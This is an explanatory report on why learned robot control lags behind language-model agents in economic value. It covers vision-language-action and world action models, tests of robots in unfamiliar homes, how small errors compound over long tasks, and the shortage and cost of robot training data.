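# Why robots create less economic value than language-model agents: data, generalisation, costs and investment

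## What is being compared: learned robot control and language-model agents

A robot is a machine that does physical work under the control of a program. A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer by using tools such as a browser, files or a code editor. In the 2020s, developers in both fields came to build their systems by taking a neural network that had already learned from huge amounts of text, images or video and adapting it to act. Businesses already pay for the work of language-model agents at large scale, but most robots that run on comparable models are still in laboratories and pilot projects.

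### Three kinds of robot

Most factory robots follow a script, repeating movements that an engineer has fixed in advance. A FANUC arm, for example, welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research group Epoch AI, puts the whole industrial robotics market at about $40 billion, most of it in fixed, repetitive jobs like this one. Scripted robots are clearly worth their cost, so the claim that robots create little value does not hold for robots in general.

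Purpose-built autonomous machines perceive and decide, but each does only one kind of work. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, picks goods from storage pods and stows them in compartments, gripping a book differently from a bag of sweets. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers. Starship's small wheeled robots deliver restaurant food, and robotaxis carry passengers. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such warehouse machines succeed more than 99% of the time, possibly 99.9%. Their builders achieved this partly by narrowing the problem. Vulcan works in a zone without people, and an employee has to bring Stretch to the right place before it can start.

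The robots that lag behind language-model agents are those run by a robot foundation model, a model trained on broad data and then used, with or without further training, to control robots on many tasks. Physical Intelligence, Figure and Google DeepMind start from models trained on images and text, 1X from a video generator, Skild AI from simulations of many robot bodies, and Generalist AI from recordings of real robots. All of them assume that broad early training works better than starting from scratch on each task, and some evidence supports this. In 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials, the Toyota Research Institute compared single-task models with a pretrained model that had been further trained on the same tasks. The pretrained model did as well or better on nearly all of them.

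Rivière and Denain found that most work on learned robot control was still in the lab as of February 2026. However, DYNA Robotics folds towels for commercial laundry customers, and Tutova (2026), in *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here*, reported that Skild AI had hundreds of robots running in factories. Such cases blur the boundary with purpose-built machines a little, since a general model used only to fold towels does the same commercial job as a machine built for it.

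### From planning to moving

Google's SayCan, which Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, tested in a real kitchen, used a language model only to plan. The team drew up 551 short skills for a mobile robot with an arm, such as picking up a particular object or opening a drawer. Given an instruction, the language model assigned each available skill a probability of being a useful next step. A second model, trained by trial and error, looked at the current scene and estimated the probability that the robot would succeed at that skill. SayCan multiplied the two and ran the skill with the highest product:

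*score of a skill = P(useful next step, given the instruction) × P(success, given the current scene)*

It then added that skill to the record of steps taken and scored the list again, repeating this until the highest-scoring entry was "done". The second factor limited the plan to what the robot could do in its surroundings. Asked for help with a spilled drink, a language model alone might suggest using a vacuum cleaner that the robot does not have. If no apple is in view, "pick up the apple" gets a low score, even if it sounds sensible. Across 101 real-world tasks, including this factor nearly doubled performance compared with versions without it.

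But separate learned controllers, not the language model, moved the arm, and they could perform only the skills on the list. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, observes that generating movements, the lower-level problem, was the bigger bottleneck for many real tasks.

A year later another Google team gave the movements to the large model as well. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, started from vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text, and trained them to answer with robot movements. They called the result a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Its control loop has four steps:

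1. The robot's camera takes a picture. The model receives it together with a question, for example what action the robot should take to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift (a photograph of the singer lies on the counter).
2. The model outputs eight whole numbers. One signals whether the task is over, six give the change in the gripper's position and rotation, and the last gives how far the gripper opens. Apart from the stop signal, each number picks one of 256 equal steps within its permitted range.
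3. The robot converts the numbers into a command and moves its arm a few inches.
4. The camera takes a new picture and the cycle starts again. A simple task may need dozens of rounds.

The design needed no new parts in the network. Language models read and write in tokens, small units of text, and the team let certain tokens stand for movements. During robot tasks, the software blocked every other token so that the model could output only movements.

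The examples of movement came from teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot remotely. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Google built three test kitchens and bought 13 robots, and over 17 months its workers recorded more than 130,000 demonstrations of tasks such as picking up objects and opening drawers. Teleoperation also includes rescuing robots remotely. Interconnects' *A realistic path to robotic foundation models* imagines a market in which someone on the other side of the world frees a stuck home robot for a small fee. Recording demonstrations is an investment in the model, while a rescue is a running cost. If a robot often needs rescuing, people are still doing part of its work from a distance.

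RT-2 moved the can to Taylor Swift, although she appeared nowhere in the robot data. The model had learned who she was from the web and how to move a can from the demonstrations. Brohan and colleagues report that it did not learn new movements from the web, and that its physical skills stayed within the range of the robot data. It was also slow, which made the robot's motions jerky. The largest version, with 55 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), ran in a data centre and sent one to three commands a second. A version with 5 billion parameters sent about five a second, while Understanding AI gives 50 as the ideal.

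By late 2026 the leading vision-language-action models (VLAs) generate up to 50 successive movements at once, so the arm no longer waits for each command. They specify these movements as continuous values instead of fixed steps. The newest models from Physical Intelligence, a startup co-founded by several members of the RT-2 team, also break a long job into written sub-steps, keep a short written record of what they have done, and generate images of what the cameras should see after the next step.

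### World action models

Those generated pictures bring a VLA close to a rival design. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *From World Models to World Action Models*, start from the world model, which predicts what will happen if the robot takes a given action. On its own a world model cannot run a robot, because something else must still choose the action. A world action model does choose, and it couples the choice to a prediction of what the cameras will observe. In its usual video-based form the contrast with a VLA is one of outputs:

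*VLA: current image + instruction → movements*

*World action model: current image + instruction → movements + predicted future images*

The case for the extra output rests on what each model learns before it is trained on robot data. VLAs get their prior knowledge from text and still images, which helps them work out what to do. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) argues that this knowledge gives little help with how a movement unfolds in space and time. The paper's example is untying a shoelace, which a VLA fails to do if its robot data never included that task. Video shows motion, and a model that already has to predict images can learn from it even though it contains no record of motor commands.

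A team at the chip company Nvidia built DreamZero on a video generator with 14 billion parameters and trained it on roughly 500 hours of robot data. The model predicts a short stretch of video and the movements that would produce it, which the robot then carries out. The software then replaces the predicted frames with those the camera recorded, which stops errors in the predicted video from accumulating. Generating video takes a lot of computation, so the team had to speed up the system 38-fold to produce about seven new batches of movements a second.

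Which design will win is unsettled. Understanding AI expects some hybrid, and Physical Intelligence's use of generated images already looks like one.

### The agent's loop

A language-model agent works through a similar cycle. The model receives an instruction and a record of what has happened so far. It then writes an action, which may be a search query, a command to run a program or a click at a point on the screen. Ordinary software executes the action and adds the result, such as an error message or the text of a web page, to the record. The cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or a person stops it.

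The VLA's camera image corresponds to the agent's error message, and the change in gripper position corresponds to the agent's command. Both systems accept instructions in plain language, and both can correct a mistake at the next turn or compound it. Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, extends the parallel by describing how a robot can be one more tool for an agent, which receives sensor data and sends motor commands. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model released in September 2026, has already controlled robot arms in this way.

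The cycles differ in how long each step can take. An agent can spend a minute on its next step while a file stays unchanged, but a robot has to react to a tipping cup before it falls. Isola notes that most robot intelligence sits on the robot and is specific to one type of robot. An agent's model, by contrast, runs in the cloud and works with much the same browser or command line everywhere. Developers can also gather data for a language model, train it and test it without touching the physical world, as Interconnects points out, but a robot model has to be tested on a robot.

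Language-model agents also took years to develop. Understanding AI traces their development from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to Claude Code, Anthropic's 2025 programming agent. In between, developers had to work out how to make models reason over long documents, use tools and keep track of long tasks. Robots will probably need at least as much work to get from a capable base model to a product.

### What counts as value

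Creating economic value means producing something worth more to people than the resources it uses up. This value can't be measured directly, so discussions of it rely on substitutes and often switch between them. Revenue is what customers pay. Profit is what remains after all costs, including the cost of developing the model. Useful output is work done to a standard that somebody accepts, such as parcels moved or software faults repaired, whether or not anyone pays for it separately.

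A robot or agent can produce useful output without bringing in revenue or making a profit. When Vulcan stows a book, Amazon gets useful output but no new revenue, because the robot's owner is also its customer. DYNA's robot folded over 200,000 towels in three months, about 2,200 a day, and 99% passed the quality check. That is good evidence of output, but it doesn't show whether DYNA made or lost money on each towel. A company can also sell robot hours or agent subscriptions below cost for years, with rising revenue and no profit. Rivière and Denain reserve their highest grade, "production deployment", for tasks with "proven economic value", and their evidence is largely that companies keep the machines in commercial service. This is a sensible test of useful output but a weaker test of profit, because a buyer may tolerate a loss in order to learn. Money from investors doesn't count as output,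 revenue or profit, since it reflects what people expect a company to earn later.

Unit economics, the revenue and cost of one more unit of work, connects the measures. In an invented example, a laundry pays five cents a towel and a robot folds 100 towels an hour, earning $5. If the machine, its power and its upkeep cost $3 an hour and remote help costs $1, the operator makes $1 an hour. If the robot gets stuck twice as often, remote help costs $2 and the profit disappears, even though the robot still folds 100 towels an hour. For an agent, the corresponding costs are computing and the time a person spends checking the result.

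In August 2026, The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* likened current robots to GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI language model that came before GPT-3 and ChatGPT. These robots still struggle to untangle cables or chop vegetables. Others think robotics is further along. Understanding AI dates the field's "GPT-3 moment" to RT-2 in 2023, and Tutova sees a "GPT moment" in today's factories.

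## How well robots cope with unfamiliar objects, places and tasks

People who disagree about how far robots have come mostly disagree about how well robots generalise, that is, how well they handle objects, places or tasks that were absent from their training data. Many robots can fold a towel in the room where they learned to do it, but far fewer can do it in an unfamiliar bedroom. A success rate therefore means little unless we know whether the robot was tested in familiar or unfamiliar conditions.

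### Four kinds of novelty

*RDT2*, a paper about a robot foundation model of the same name, notes that most systems work well only in the settings and on the hardware used to train them, and that adapting them to "new homes, objects, instructions, or robot arms" is costly. Showing that a robot can handle each of these changes requires a different kind of evidence.

Unfamiliar objects are easier to test than unfamiliar places or tasks. Testers might give the robot a mug of a different shape or a towel of a different fabric, but they have to check that the training data contains nothing like it. An object's condition can also be unfamiliar. Rivière and Denain point out that nobody had tested kitchen robots on both nearly full and nearly empty dishwashers, or on both dried and fresh food. They think coping with these differences may be harder than moving to another kitchen.

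To test a robot in an unfamiliar place, developers have to take it somewhere they have never recorded data. They need several such places, since a single new kitchen may happen to resemble one in the training set. In a new home, the beds may be a different height, the lamps may cast different shadows, and the robot may have less floor space to stand on.

The claim that a robot has done an unfamiliar task is stronger than the claim that it has coped with an unfamiliar object or place, and harder to prove. RT-2 moved a can to a photograph of a singer who did not appear in its robot data, but it had already learned the movement from that data. A new task needs movements, or a sequence of them, that no demonstration covers. *π0.7* (Physical Intelligence, 2026), the announcement of a model released that April, describes a robot loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the company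 had collected no demonstrations. Its engineers then searched the training data and found two recordings of a robot pushing an air fryer shut, along with related material in a public dataset. The accompanying paper, also titled *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), concedes that it is hard to establish which tasks are truly unseen in a dataset of this size.

The fourth kind is an unfamiliar robot body. Robot arms differ in length, weight and grip, so a movement that works on one may fail on another. Developers must show that their data contains no recordings of the test robot doing the task, though it may contain recordings of that robot doing other things.

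### Epoch AI's assessment of February 2026

Rivière and Denain chose 14 tasks for their survey: five industrial, six household and three in navigation. They wanted tasks that mattered economically, drew on skills useful elsewhere, and had been demonstrated by companies often enough to judge. For each task, they reviewed the best-performing robot, humanoid or not, looking at its reliability, speed compared with a person, cost, operating limits, and how well it coped with new environments and objects. They excluded robots that followed a script or were steered by a person.

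They ran no trials of their own. Their evidence was company demonstrations, papers, records of commercial use and interviews with roboticists, so a company's choice of what to film could still affect a grade. The grades form a ladder:

1. *Early research stage:* robots have shown only fragments of the task.
2. *Significant limits in lab:* robots have shown individual skills, under severe constraints.
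3. *Validated in lab:* robots have shown most of the necessary abilities in controlled settings, with reasonable reliability.
4. *Pilot deployment:* robots do the task in the real world, but in a small area or a narrow role.
5. *Production deployment:* robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value, and meet the field's standards of safety and quality.

| Task | Grade | Best evidence | What was missing |
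|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting cables inside a PC | Significant limits in lab | One system inserted four types of rigid connector with 100% success, at 27 seconds each. The battery maker CATL claims 99% with flexible cables. | Any attempt at the full job in a cramped case |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research stage | A Berkeley robot held planks in position while a person did all the screwing. | Tools, varied parts, other furniture |
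| Sorting packages on a conveyor | Validated in lab | A Figure humanoid exceeded 95% in an uncut one-hour video, about four times slower than a worker. | Commercial use, other package types |
| Picking and placing warehouse goods | Production deployment | Vulcan and Stretch work in real warehouses. | Free movement around the site |
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | Physical Intelligence reported 95% on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. DYNA's robot folded over 850 napkins in 24 hours, with 99.4% success. | Commercial use on the full range of clothes |
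| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | Physical Intelligence's robot put things away and made beds in unfamiliar homes. | Reliable success at the first try |

Among the other eight tasks, cooking a simple meal was also at the early research stage. Cleaning a kitchen, watering plants, taking out the trash and inserting small objects such as keys all had significant limits. Navigation tasks were further along, with food delivery and carrying people through buildings at the pilot stage and underwater inspection in production. Rivière and Denain attribute this to tolerance for error, since a robot can be 10 cm off course when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass.

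The grades also depend on how much novelty each task definition required. The assembly robot had to build a furniture model it had not trained on, and the cooking robot had to learn a new recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations. The package-sorting robot only had to handle the usual mix of boxes and bags, so its higher grade does not show that it adapts better.

The survey's main finding is that companies rarely demonstrate transfer. Most demonstrations showed a robot fine-tuned (trained further) for one task in one setting, and Rivière and Denain advise readers to assume nothing beyond that. Skild AI's robot put a pair of earphones into their charging case, and Physical Intelligence's robot turned keys in a lockbox and a door. Neither company showed its robot handling other items or locks, and a robot that can open only one door probably has little commercial value. Laundry and tidying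 were the exceptions among household tasks, mostly because of Physical Intelligence, whose π0.6 model could fold 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home.

### Tests in unfamiliar homes

*π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence's paper on an earlier model, covers trials in real homes, in three kitchens and three bedrooms that the training data did not include. The three scored jobs were putting items in a drawer, laundry in a basket and dishes in a sink. For each job, the robot received a simple command and the model worked out the steps. The company reports consistent success, while Rivière and Denain observe that the robot often failed on its first try. All three jobs consist of picking things up and putting them down, so the new elements were the rooms and the objects.

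The company's tests of π0.7 were broader. Ai and colleagues gave the robot 14 scenarios in four unfamiliar kitchens and two unfamiliar bedrooms. Each scenario had three to six instructions in a row, such as putting items away or wiping up a spill. π0.7 followed a much larger share of the instructions than the company's two previous models. This doesn't measure how many jobs the robot finished, because a robot that follows five out of six instructions scores 83% but may still leave the job unfinished.

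The same team tested π0.7 on an unfamiliar robot body. Most of the team's laundry-folding data came from small, light arms, and none came from the UR5e, a longer and much heavier industrial arm. π0.7 succeeded in 80% of its attempts to fold shirts with a pair of UR5es. Ten experienced operators, who averaged 375 hours of teleoperation, succeeded in 80.6% when they first tried the task by remote control on the same arms. The model also gripped the cloth differently. Operators of the small robot often tilt the gripper to pin the fabric to the table, whereas π0.7 brought the larger gripper straight down, which suits the UR5e better. This is good evidence of transfer between bodies, but the human benchmark is modest because even experienced operators are clumsy when they first use an awkward machine.

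Results on unfamiliar tasks were mixed. π0.7 could do some short ones without preparation, such as pressing the plunger of a French press or spinning a desk fan. In the air-fryer job, it made a few false starts and completed only part of the work. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The team then used those spoken instructions to train a planner, with no new recordings of movement, after which the robot could do the job alone. Overall, Ai and colleagues report success rates that often exceed 90% on tasks in the training data and range from 60% to 80% on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar pairings of task and robot. The difference is a rough measure of how much unfamiliarity lowers success rates, although the two groups contain different tasks.

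Figure's test, published on 17 September 2026, was larger and had stricter scoring. Earlier versions of Helix, the model that controls its humanoids, could unload dishwashers and tidy rooms. But Figure had trained them on data from the places where they would work, according to Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*. For Helix 2.5 it rented 30 homes around San Francisco and sent in robots without recording anything there first. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) gives the full count:

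| Task | What counted as success | Successful trials | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | Pillows and quilt in place, bed covered | 94 of 140 | 67% |
| Folding towels | All four folded and in the basket | 87 of 140 | 62% |
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 56 of 140 | 40% |
| All three | | 237 of 420 | 56% |

Figure gave no credit for partial success, and a trial failed if it ran over time or a person had to step in for safety. The homes, their layouts and the objects were new to the robot. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, an AI model and human reviewers checked that the test objects did not appear in the data for the three tasks. Figure had already trained the model on all three tasks elsewhere, so its term "zero-shot" applies only to the places and objects.

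A comparison model with the same design and task data, but without pretraining on Figure's recordings of human behaviour, completed about 9% of the trials, compared with 56% for Helix 2.5. Because only the pretraining differed, this is strong evidence that broad experience helped the robot cope with unfamiliar homes. Some of Helix 2.5's remaining failures may be due to the length of the jobs, so measuring how much the unfamiliar homes still hurt its performance would require its score in a familiar home under the same rules.

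Tony Zhao, who runs the competing home-robot company Sunday Robotics, replied that useful work takes reliability as well as generalisation, and that Figure's robot had failed almost half the time. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing a rival humanoid system, argued that a robot generalises only if it works in a new place every time, and that Figure's method of imitating people had therefore failed to generalise at all. Ensslen's definition makes reliability part of generalisation, and most human beginners would not meet it either. Zhao's objection is harder to answer, because a household with children and breakable things cannot use a robot that fails this often. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) notes that Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics is not solved. 极客公园 adds that GPT-6 has raised expectations, because it can attempt robot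 tasks it never trained on and use the results to correct itself.

Figure and Physical Intelligence ran these tests themselves. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) describes Figure's tests as blind, presumably meaning that the people scoring a trial did not know which model was running. Blind scoring guards against generous scores but not against a favourable choice of homes. The reporter from 极客公园 thought the 30 homes still looked a lot like well-lit show flats.

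Independent testing is scarce because it takes real robots, and someone has to put everything back after each attempt. RoboArena spreads this work among volunteers, who compare two models at a time. The results determine each model's Elo rating, a score also used in chess, which rises when a model beats strong opponents. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* favours such tournaments because they need fewer expensive trials, and because varied requests from many people are harder to prepare for than a fixed test. However, a rating only ranks the models, so a buyer can't use it to work out how often the best one would finish a job. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* also reports that some teams abused the system by volunteering to assess models and then often leaving their assigned evaluations incomplete.

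Stanford's AI Index found that robots fail roughly 88% of household tasks (cited in Ticong, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*). This is much worse than Figure's result but does not contradict it, because the failure rate depends heavily on which tasks are chosen and whether the robots are real or simulated.

### Why small errors ruin long tasks

Figure's score for tidying toys looks less poor once one counts the toys. Suppose a job has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p* whatever happened before, and a single failure spoils the job. Then

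*P(whole job succeeds) = pⁿ*

A robot that is 95% reliable at each step finishes a 20-step task 36% of the time. At 99% per step it finishes 82% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 98% of the time. Going from 95% to 99% therefore more than doubles the number of finished jobs, though the improvement looks slight in a demonstration of one step.

The same formula can convert the success rate for a whole task into a rate per item. If tidying 14 toys succeeds 40% of the time, the robot deals with each toy correctly about 94% of the time. A 62% success rate on four towels implies about 89% per towel. Zhao's company reports that its model, ACT-2, folded 778 of 785 garments (99.1%), counting each garment as a separate trial. At that rate, it would fold four in a row about 96% of the time. The different way of counting therefore explains only a small part of its lead over Figure, although differences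 in the garments and settings may explain more.

The steps in a real job are not independent. A robot may fail every time in one cramped bedroom and have no trouble in the next, and if failures cluster like this, more jobs succeed than the formula predicts from the average. One error can also make others more likely. If one pull leaves a quilt twisted, the next pull is harder, and the chance of success then falls as the job goes on.

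More important, a failed step need not end the job. Let *r* be the share of failures that the robot both notices and can undo, and give it one more try at the same odds:

*P(step succeeds) = p + (1 − p) × r × p*

If *p*, the success rate per attempt, is 95% and the robot can retry every failed step once, its success rate per step rises to 99.75%, and it completes a 20-step job 95% of the time instead of 36%. If it can retry after only half its failures, it completes the job 59% of the time. In this example, allowing one retry after every failure raises the job's success rate more than cutting the error rate per step from 5% to 1%.

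Some robots already recover in this way. In a Figure video described by 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), a robot running Helix 2.5 missed its grip on the last object in a room and tried again from another angle. Generalist reports that when a robot running its GEN-1 model knocks a washer out of position in the gripper, it may put the washer down and pick it up again, wedge it partway into a slot to get a better hold, or use its other hand. Recovery takes time, and Figure's robot was already slow, taking more than five minutes for four towels in the same set of Figure's videos.

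Other mistakes, such as dropping and breaking a glass, cannot be undone. Rivière and Denain note that the timing in cooking often leaves no chance to correct an error. A robot also cannot fix a mistake it fails to notice. A person can step in when a robot cannot recover, as Amazon's staff do in the rare cases when Vulcan cannot handle an item.

### Practising for the test

Robots achieve their highest success rates on the exact tasks they have trained on. One example is the "Robot Olympics", a set of household challenges that its designer meant to be out of reach for robots with cameras but no sense of touch. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer admits having "wildly underestimated" such machines. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence announced that it had solved a series of the challenges, including turning a key and making a peanut butter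 sandwich, by fine-tuning its latest model. The designer says such training takes hundreds of teleoperated demonstrations per task. For most of the tasks the company collected under nine hours of data, and average success was around 52%.

These results show that a robot with simple grippers and no touch sensors can do very delicate work. They provide little evidence about generalisation, because the robot was tested in the conditions it had practised in. Measuring generalisation requires changing something after training ends. If the test uses the same lock and table as the demonstrations, a model can succeed by learning that lock on that table. Rivière and Denain saw a hint of this in the demonstrations with a key, where the robot turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole. Physical Intelligence itself wrote in 2025 that developers typically design impressive demonstrations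 for one environment and often collect the data in the test scene or somewhere very similar.

GEN-1, which Generalist released in April 2026, is the clearest case of a very high score after brief training. With about one hour of robot data for each task, it averaged 99% success, compared with 64% for the previous model, GEN-0, and 19% for a version without pretraining on the same tasks. Generalist gives separate scores for only three tasks (servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones), and the averages match those scores. The company chose the tasks and ran the tests itself, and it says that not every task it tried reached 99%.

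Generalist also filmed long runs without human intervention. GEN-1 folded 86 T-shirts in a row, packed 100 phones, folded 200 boxes, serviced more than 200 vacuum cleaners and packed more than 1,800 blocks. It also sorted car parts into kits for over an hour. These runs are more convincing than short clips, but those with fewer repetitions leave more uncertainty about the success rate. Even if all 86 shirts came out right, the true rate for shirts could plausibly be as low as 97%, while a perfect run of 1,800 blocks would put the rate for blocks above 99.8%.

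The model had already trained on both the task and the robot before these trials. Its pretraining used recordings of people wearing sensors and no robot data, so it had to learn both the task and how to control the robot within that one hour. GEN-1's results are therefore evidence of fast learning, and the gap between 19% and 99% suggests that most of the speed comes from pretraining.

Generalist's next model, GEN-1.5, needs even less preparation. According to eWeek's *Watch Once, Learn Fast*, it can attempt a task after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training. Its average success rate over 10 tasks was 59%, rising to 83% after brief training on five minutes of data. tbreak notes that the tasks were short and simple, such as opening a jar or unzipping a pencil pouch. A 59% success rate on one short task is far too low for a job of 20 steps, but showing a robot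 something once is much closer to how people instruct a language-model agent.

### When quick adaptation is enough

A business may not need its robot to generalise. A factory that packs the same phone all year gains nothing from a robot that can also do other tasks, and an hour of demonstrations is worthwhile if the robot then works for months. Rivière and Denain accept this for warehouses and factories that can arrange the surroundings to suit the machine. USV, an investment firm with a stake in Generalist, goes further, arguing that "reliability at speed" decides whether a robot is commercially viable now that training for a specific task is much faster. USV has an interest in saying so, but DYNA's towel-folding robots fit the argument.

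Adaptation takes more than the hour of recording, however. According to Sacra, which publishes research for investors, Generalist first defines the customer's job, then recreates it on its own premises with the customer's parts and measures of success, and then adapts the model. Whether this pays depends on how long the job stays the same. If a robot earns $1 an hour after running costs and its set-up costs $10,000 (both figures are invented), the owner needs 10,000 hours of unchanged work to recover the money, which is more than a year of running non-stop. A large warehouse can offer that, but a workshop that changes its products every month or a construction site that changes every day cannot.

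Homes are the hardest case. Nobody wants to retrain a robot after buying a new duvet or different pans, as Rivière and Denain put it, and no company could afford to send an engineer to each household. Laundry businesses lie somewhere in between. One of Physical Intelligence's partners folds clothes for laundromats and private homes, where sizes and fabrics vary widely. In an account that Physical Intelligence published in February 2026, the partner reports that the company's models improved the quality and speed of folding and reduced the number of interventions by its remote staff.

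In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened a trial version of a service that lets customers upload data from their own robots, fine-tune its latest models on that data and run the resulting model from the cloud.

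## How large the shortage of robot data is, and what an hour of data costs

All the success rates above depend on recordings that somebody had to make, such as hundreds of demonstrations with a key or an hour of packing phones. Language models, by contrast, train mostly on text that people had already written for other reasons and put on the internet.

### Why text was free and robot data is not

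A language model learns by predicting how a piece of text continues. The text itself contains the right answer, so almost any page can be used for training, and cutting the page off at different points produces many examples. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, notes that GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens and that today's largest models use tens of trillions. Potter cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that the world's stock of good, accessible text is around 300 trillion tokens.

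A robot model has to learn which movement to make, and hardly anyone records movements. Each training example has to combine the camera images and the position of every joint with what the robot did next. In behavioural cloning, the model predicts the next movement, and training adjusts the model to bring its prediction closer to the recorded movement. An online video of someone turning a key is not a complete training example, because it shows the hand but gives no joint angles.

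Any language model can learn from the same sentence, but joint angles recorded on a robot are specific to that robot's body. The recordings also depend on the robot's setup and surroundings, since a camera on the wrist records a different view from one on the ceiling, and a pull that opens one drawer may jam another.

Developers have therefore relied on teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot while a computer records video and the robot's joint positions. The data fits the robot because the robot produced it. But each hour of data requires a robot and an operator, who often can't feel what the gripper is touching. Potter believes only a fraction of these recordings are useful for training.

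### How much robot data exists

In June 2026, Allshire, Singh and colleagues released ABC-130K, the largest open collection of recordings of teleoperated robots (*Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*). It contains 3,553 hours of two-armed robots doing 195 tasks, from throwing bottles into a bin to pulling a credit card out of a wallet. The 134,806 recordings last about a minute and a half on average.

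The table compares it with other collections. The additional figures come from the companies and from Davison's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*. For Ambi Robotics, the source is a seminar announcement by MIT LIDS, a research laboratory.

| Collection | Hours | What made the movements | Open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROID | 350 | One type of robot arm, in more than 500 scenes | Yes |
| Open X-Embodiment | about 2,000 | 22 types of robot, from 21 institutions | Yes |
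| AgiBot-World | about 3,000 | Two-armed robots that cost $30,000 each | Yes |
| ABC-130K | 3,553 | Two-armed stations that cost $8,000 each | Yes |
| Physical Intelligence's data for π0 | about 10,000 | Robots | No |
| Scale AI | over 100,000 | Robots, some under human control and some autonomous | No |
| Ambi Robotics | 200,000 | Package-sorting robots at work | No |
| Generalist | 500,000 | People wearing sensors | No |

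The open datasets are small even when combined. *MM-ABC* (2026) pooled 12 datasets from 17 robot bodies and had 5,166 hours left after cleaning, about seven months of continuous recording. Collecting such data is also laborious. DROID's 350 hours took 50 people on three continents, and Davison reports that one of them spent much of the project driving robots around in rented vans.

The very large private datasets mostly record people rather than robots. Generalist has half a million hours of such data, and Xiaomi used more than 100,000 hours recorded with handheld grippers for *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026). DYNA Robotics (2026) reports over a million hours of video filmed from the worker's point of view. Nvidia also has a million hours, and it made a tenth of them public in November 2026 (O'Shei, 2026, *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*).

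Estimates of the world total depend heavily on the definition. 量子位's *冲刺全球首个100万小时具身数据！三家国产公司，联手了* (2026) cites a research firm's estimate of about 500,000 hours of high-quality interaction data worldwide, but Generalist alone says it has at least that much. The same article reports that the Chinese startup Riemann trained a model on 232,000 hours and wants a million by the end of 2026.

### The 100,000-year gap

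Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the best-known measure of the shortage in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025). A person would need about 100,000 years to read or view everything used to train a large vision-language model, according to an estimate that originated with Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. The largest dataset of teleoperated robots Goldberg knew of at the time held about one year of recordings.

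A calculation for text alone comes out close to Goldberg's figure. It starts from 15 trillion tokens, the size that *Five Orders of Magnitude on Purpose* (2026) takes as typical for a leading language model, and assumes three words for every four tokens:

1. 15 trillion tokens × 0.75 ≈ 11 trillion words
2. 11 trillion words ÷ 250 words a minute ≈ 45 billion minutes
3. 45 billion minutes ÷ 60 = 750 million hours
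4. 750 million hours ÷ 8,766 hours in a year ≈ 86,000 years

ABC-130K would have to be about 210,000 times larger to reach 750 million hours. Ambi's data would have to grow 3,750-fold and Generalist's 1,500-fold.

Goldberg also wrote that at current rates of data collection, a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years. This holds only if the world keeps recording one year of data per year. If the amount recorded doubled annually, the total would pass 100,000 years' worth after about 17 years. Goldberg was still using the 100,000-year figure in January 2026, in an interview published as Goldberg and Euchner (2026), *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*. By then Generalist had recorded 270,000 hours of data, or about 31 years, although not with robots.

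A bigger problem is that an hour of reading and an hour of robot movement are not comparable amounts of data. Somebody chose every word on a page, and the next page usually contains something new, while a camera above a table records nearly the same picture thousands of times.

The roboticist Chris Paxton tried a different conversion in *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* The target was 2 trillion tokens, enough to train Llama 2, a 2023 language model. The robot takes ten pictures a second, and Paxton counts each picture as only one useful token because most of it repeats the last. At that rate, a robot running nonstop would need about 6,300 years to collect that much data. Allowing for the time when the robot produces nothing useful, Paxton raised the estimate to 70,000 robot-years, or 70 years for a fleet of 1,000 robots.

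Paxton admits that a picture normally takes up hundreds of tokens. If each picture counts as 200 tokens and all of them are useful, a robot produces 7.2 million tokens an hour. Counting this way cuts the time needed to reach 15 trillion tokens from 750 million hours to about 2 million. Ambi's robots, with 200,000 hours, would have about a tenth of that.

Robot models also don't have to learn everything from robot data. VLAs learn much of what they know from text and images, so they don't need as many hours of robot recordings as it would take to read a language model's training text. The number of hours they do need has to be found empirically and can't be calculated from this comparison.

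### What the hours would cost

At roughly $100 an hour, 750 million hours of teleoperation would cost $75 billion and require 375,000 people to work full-time for a year.

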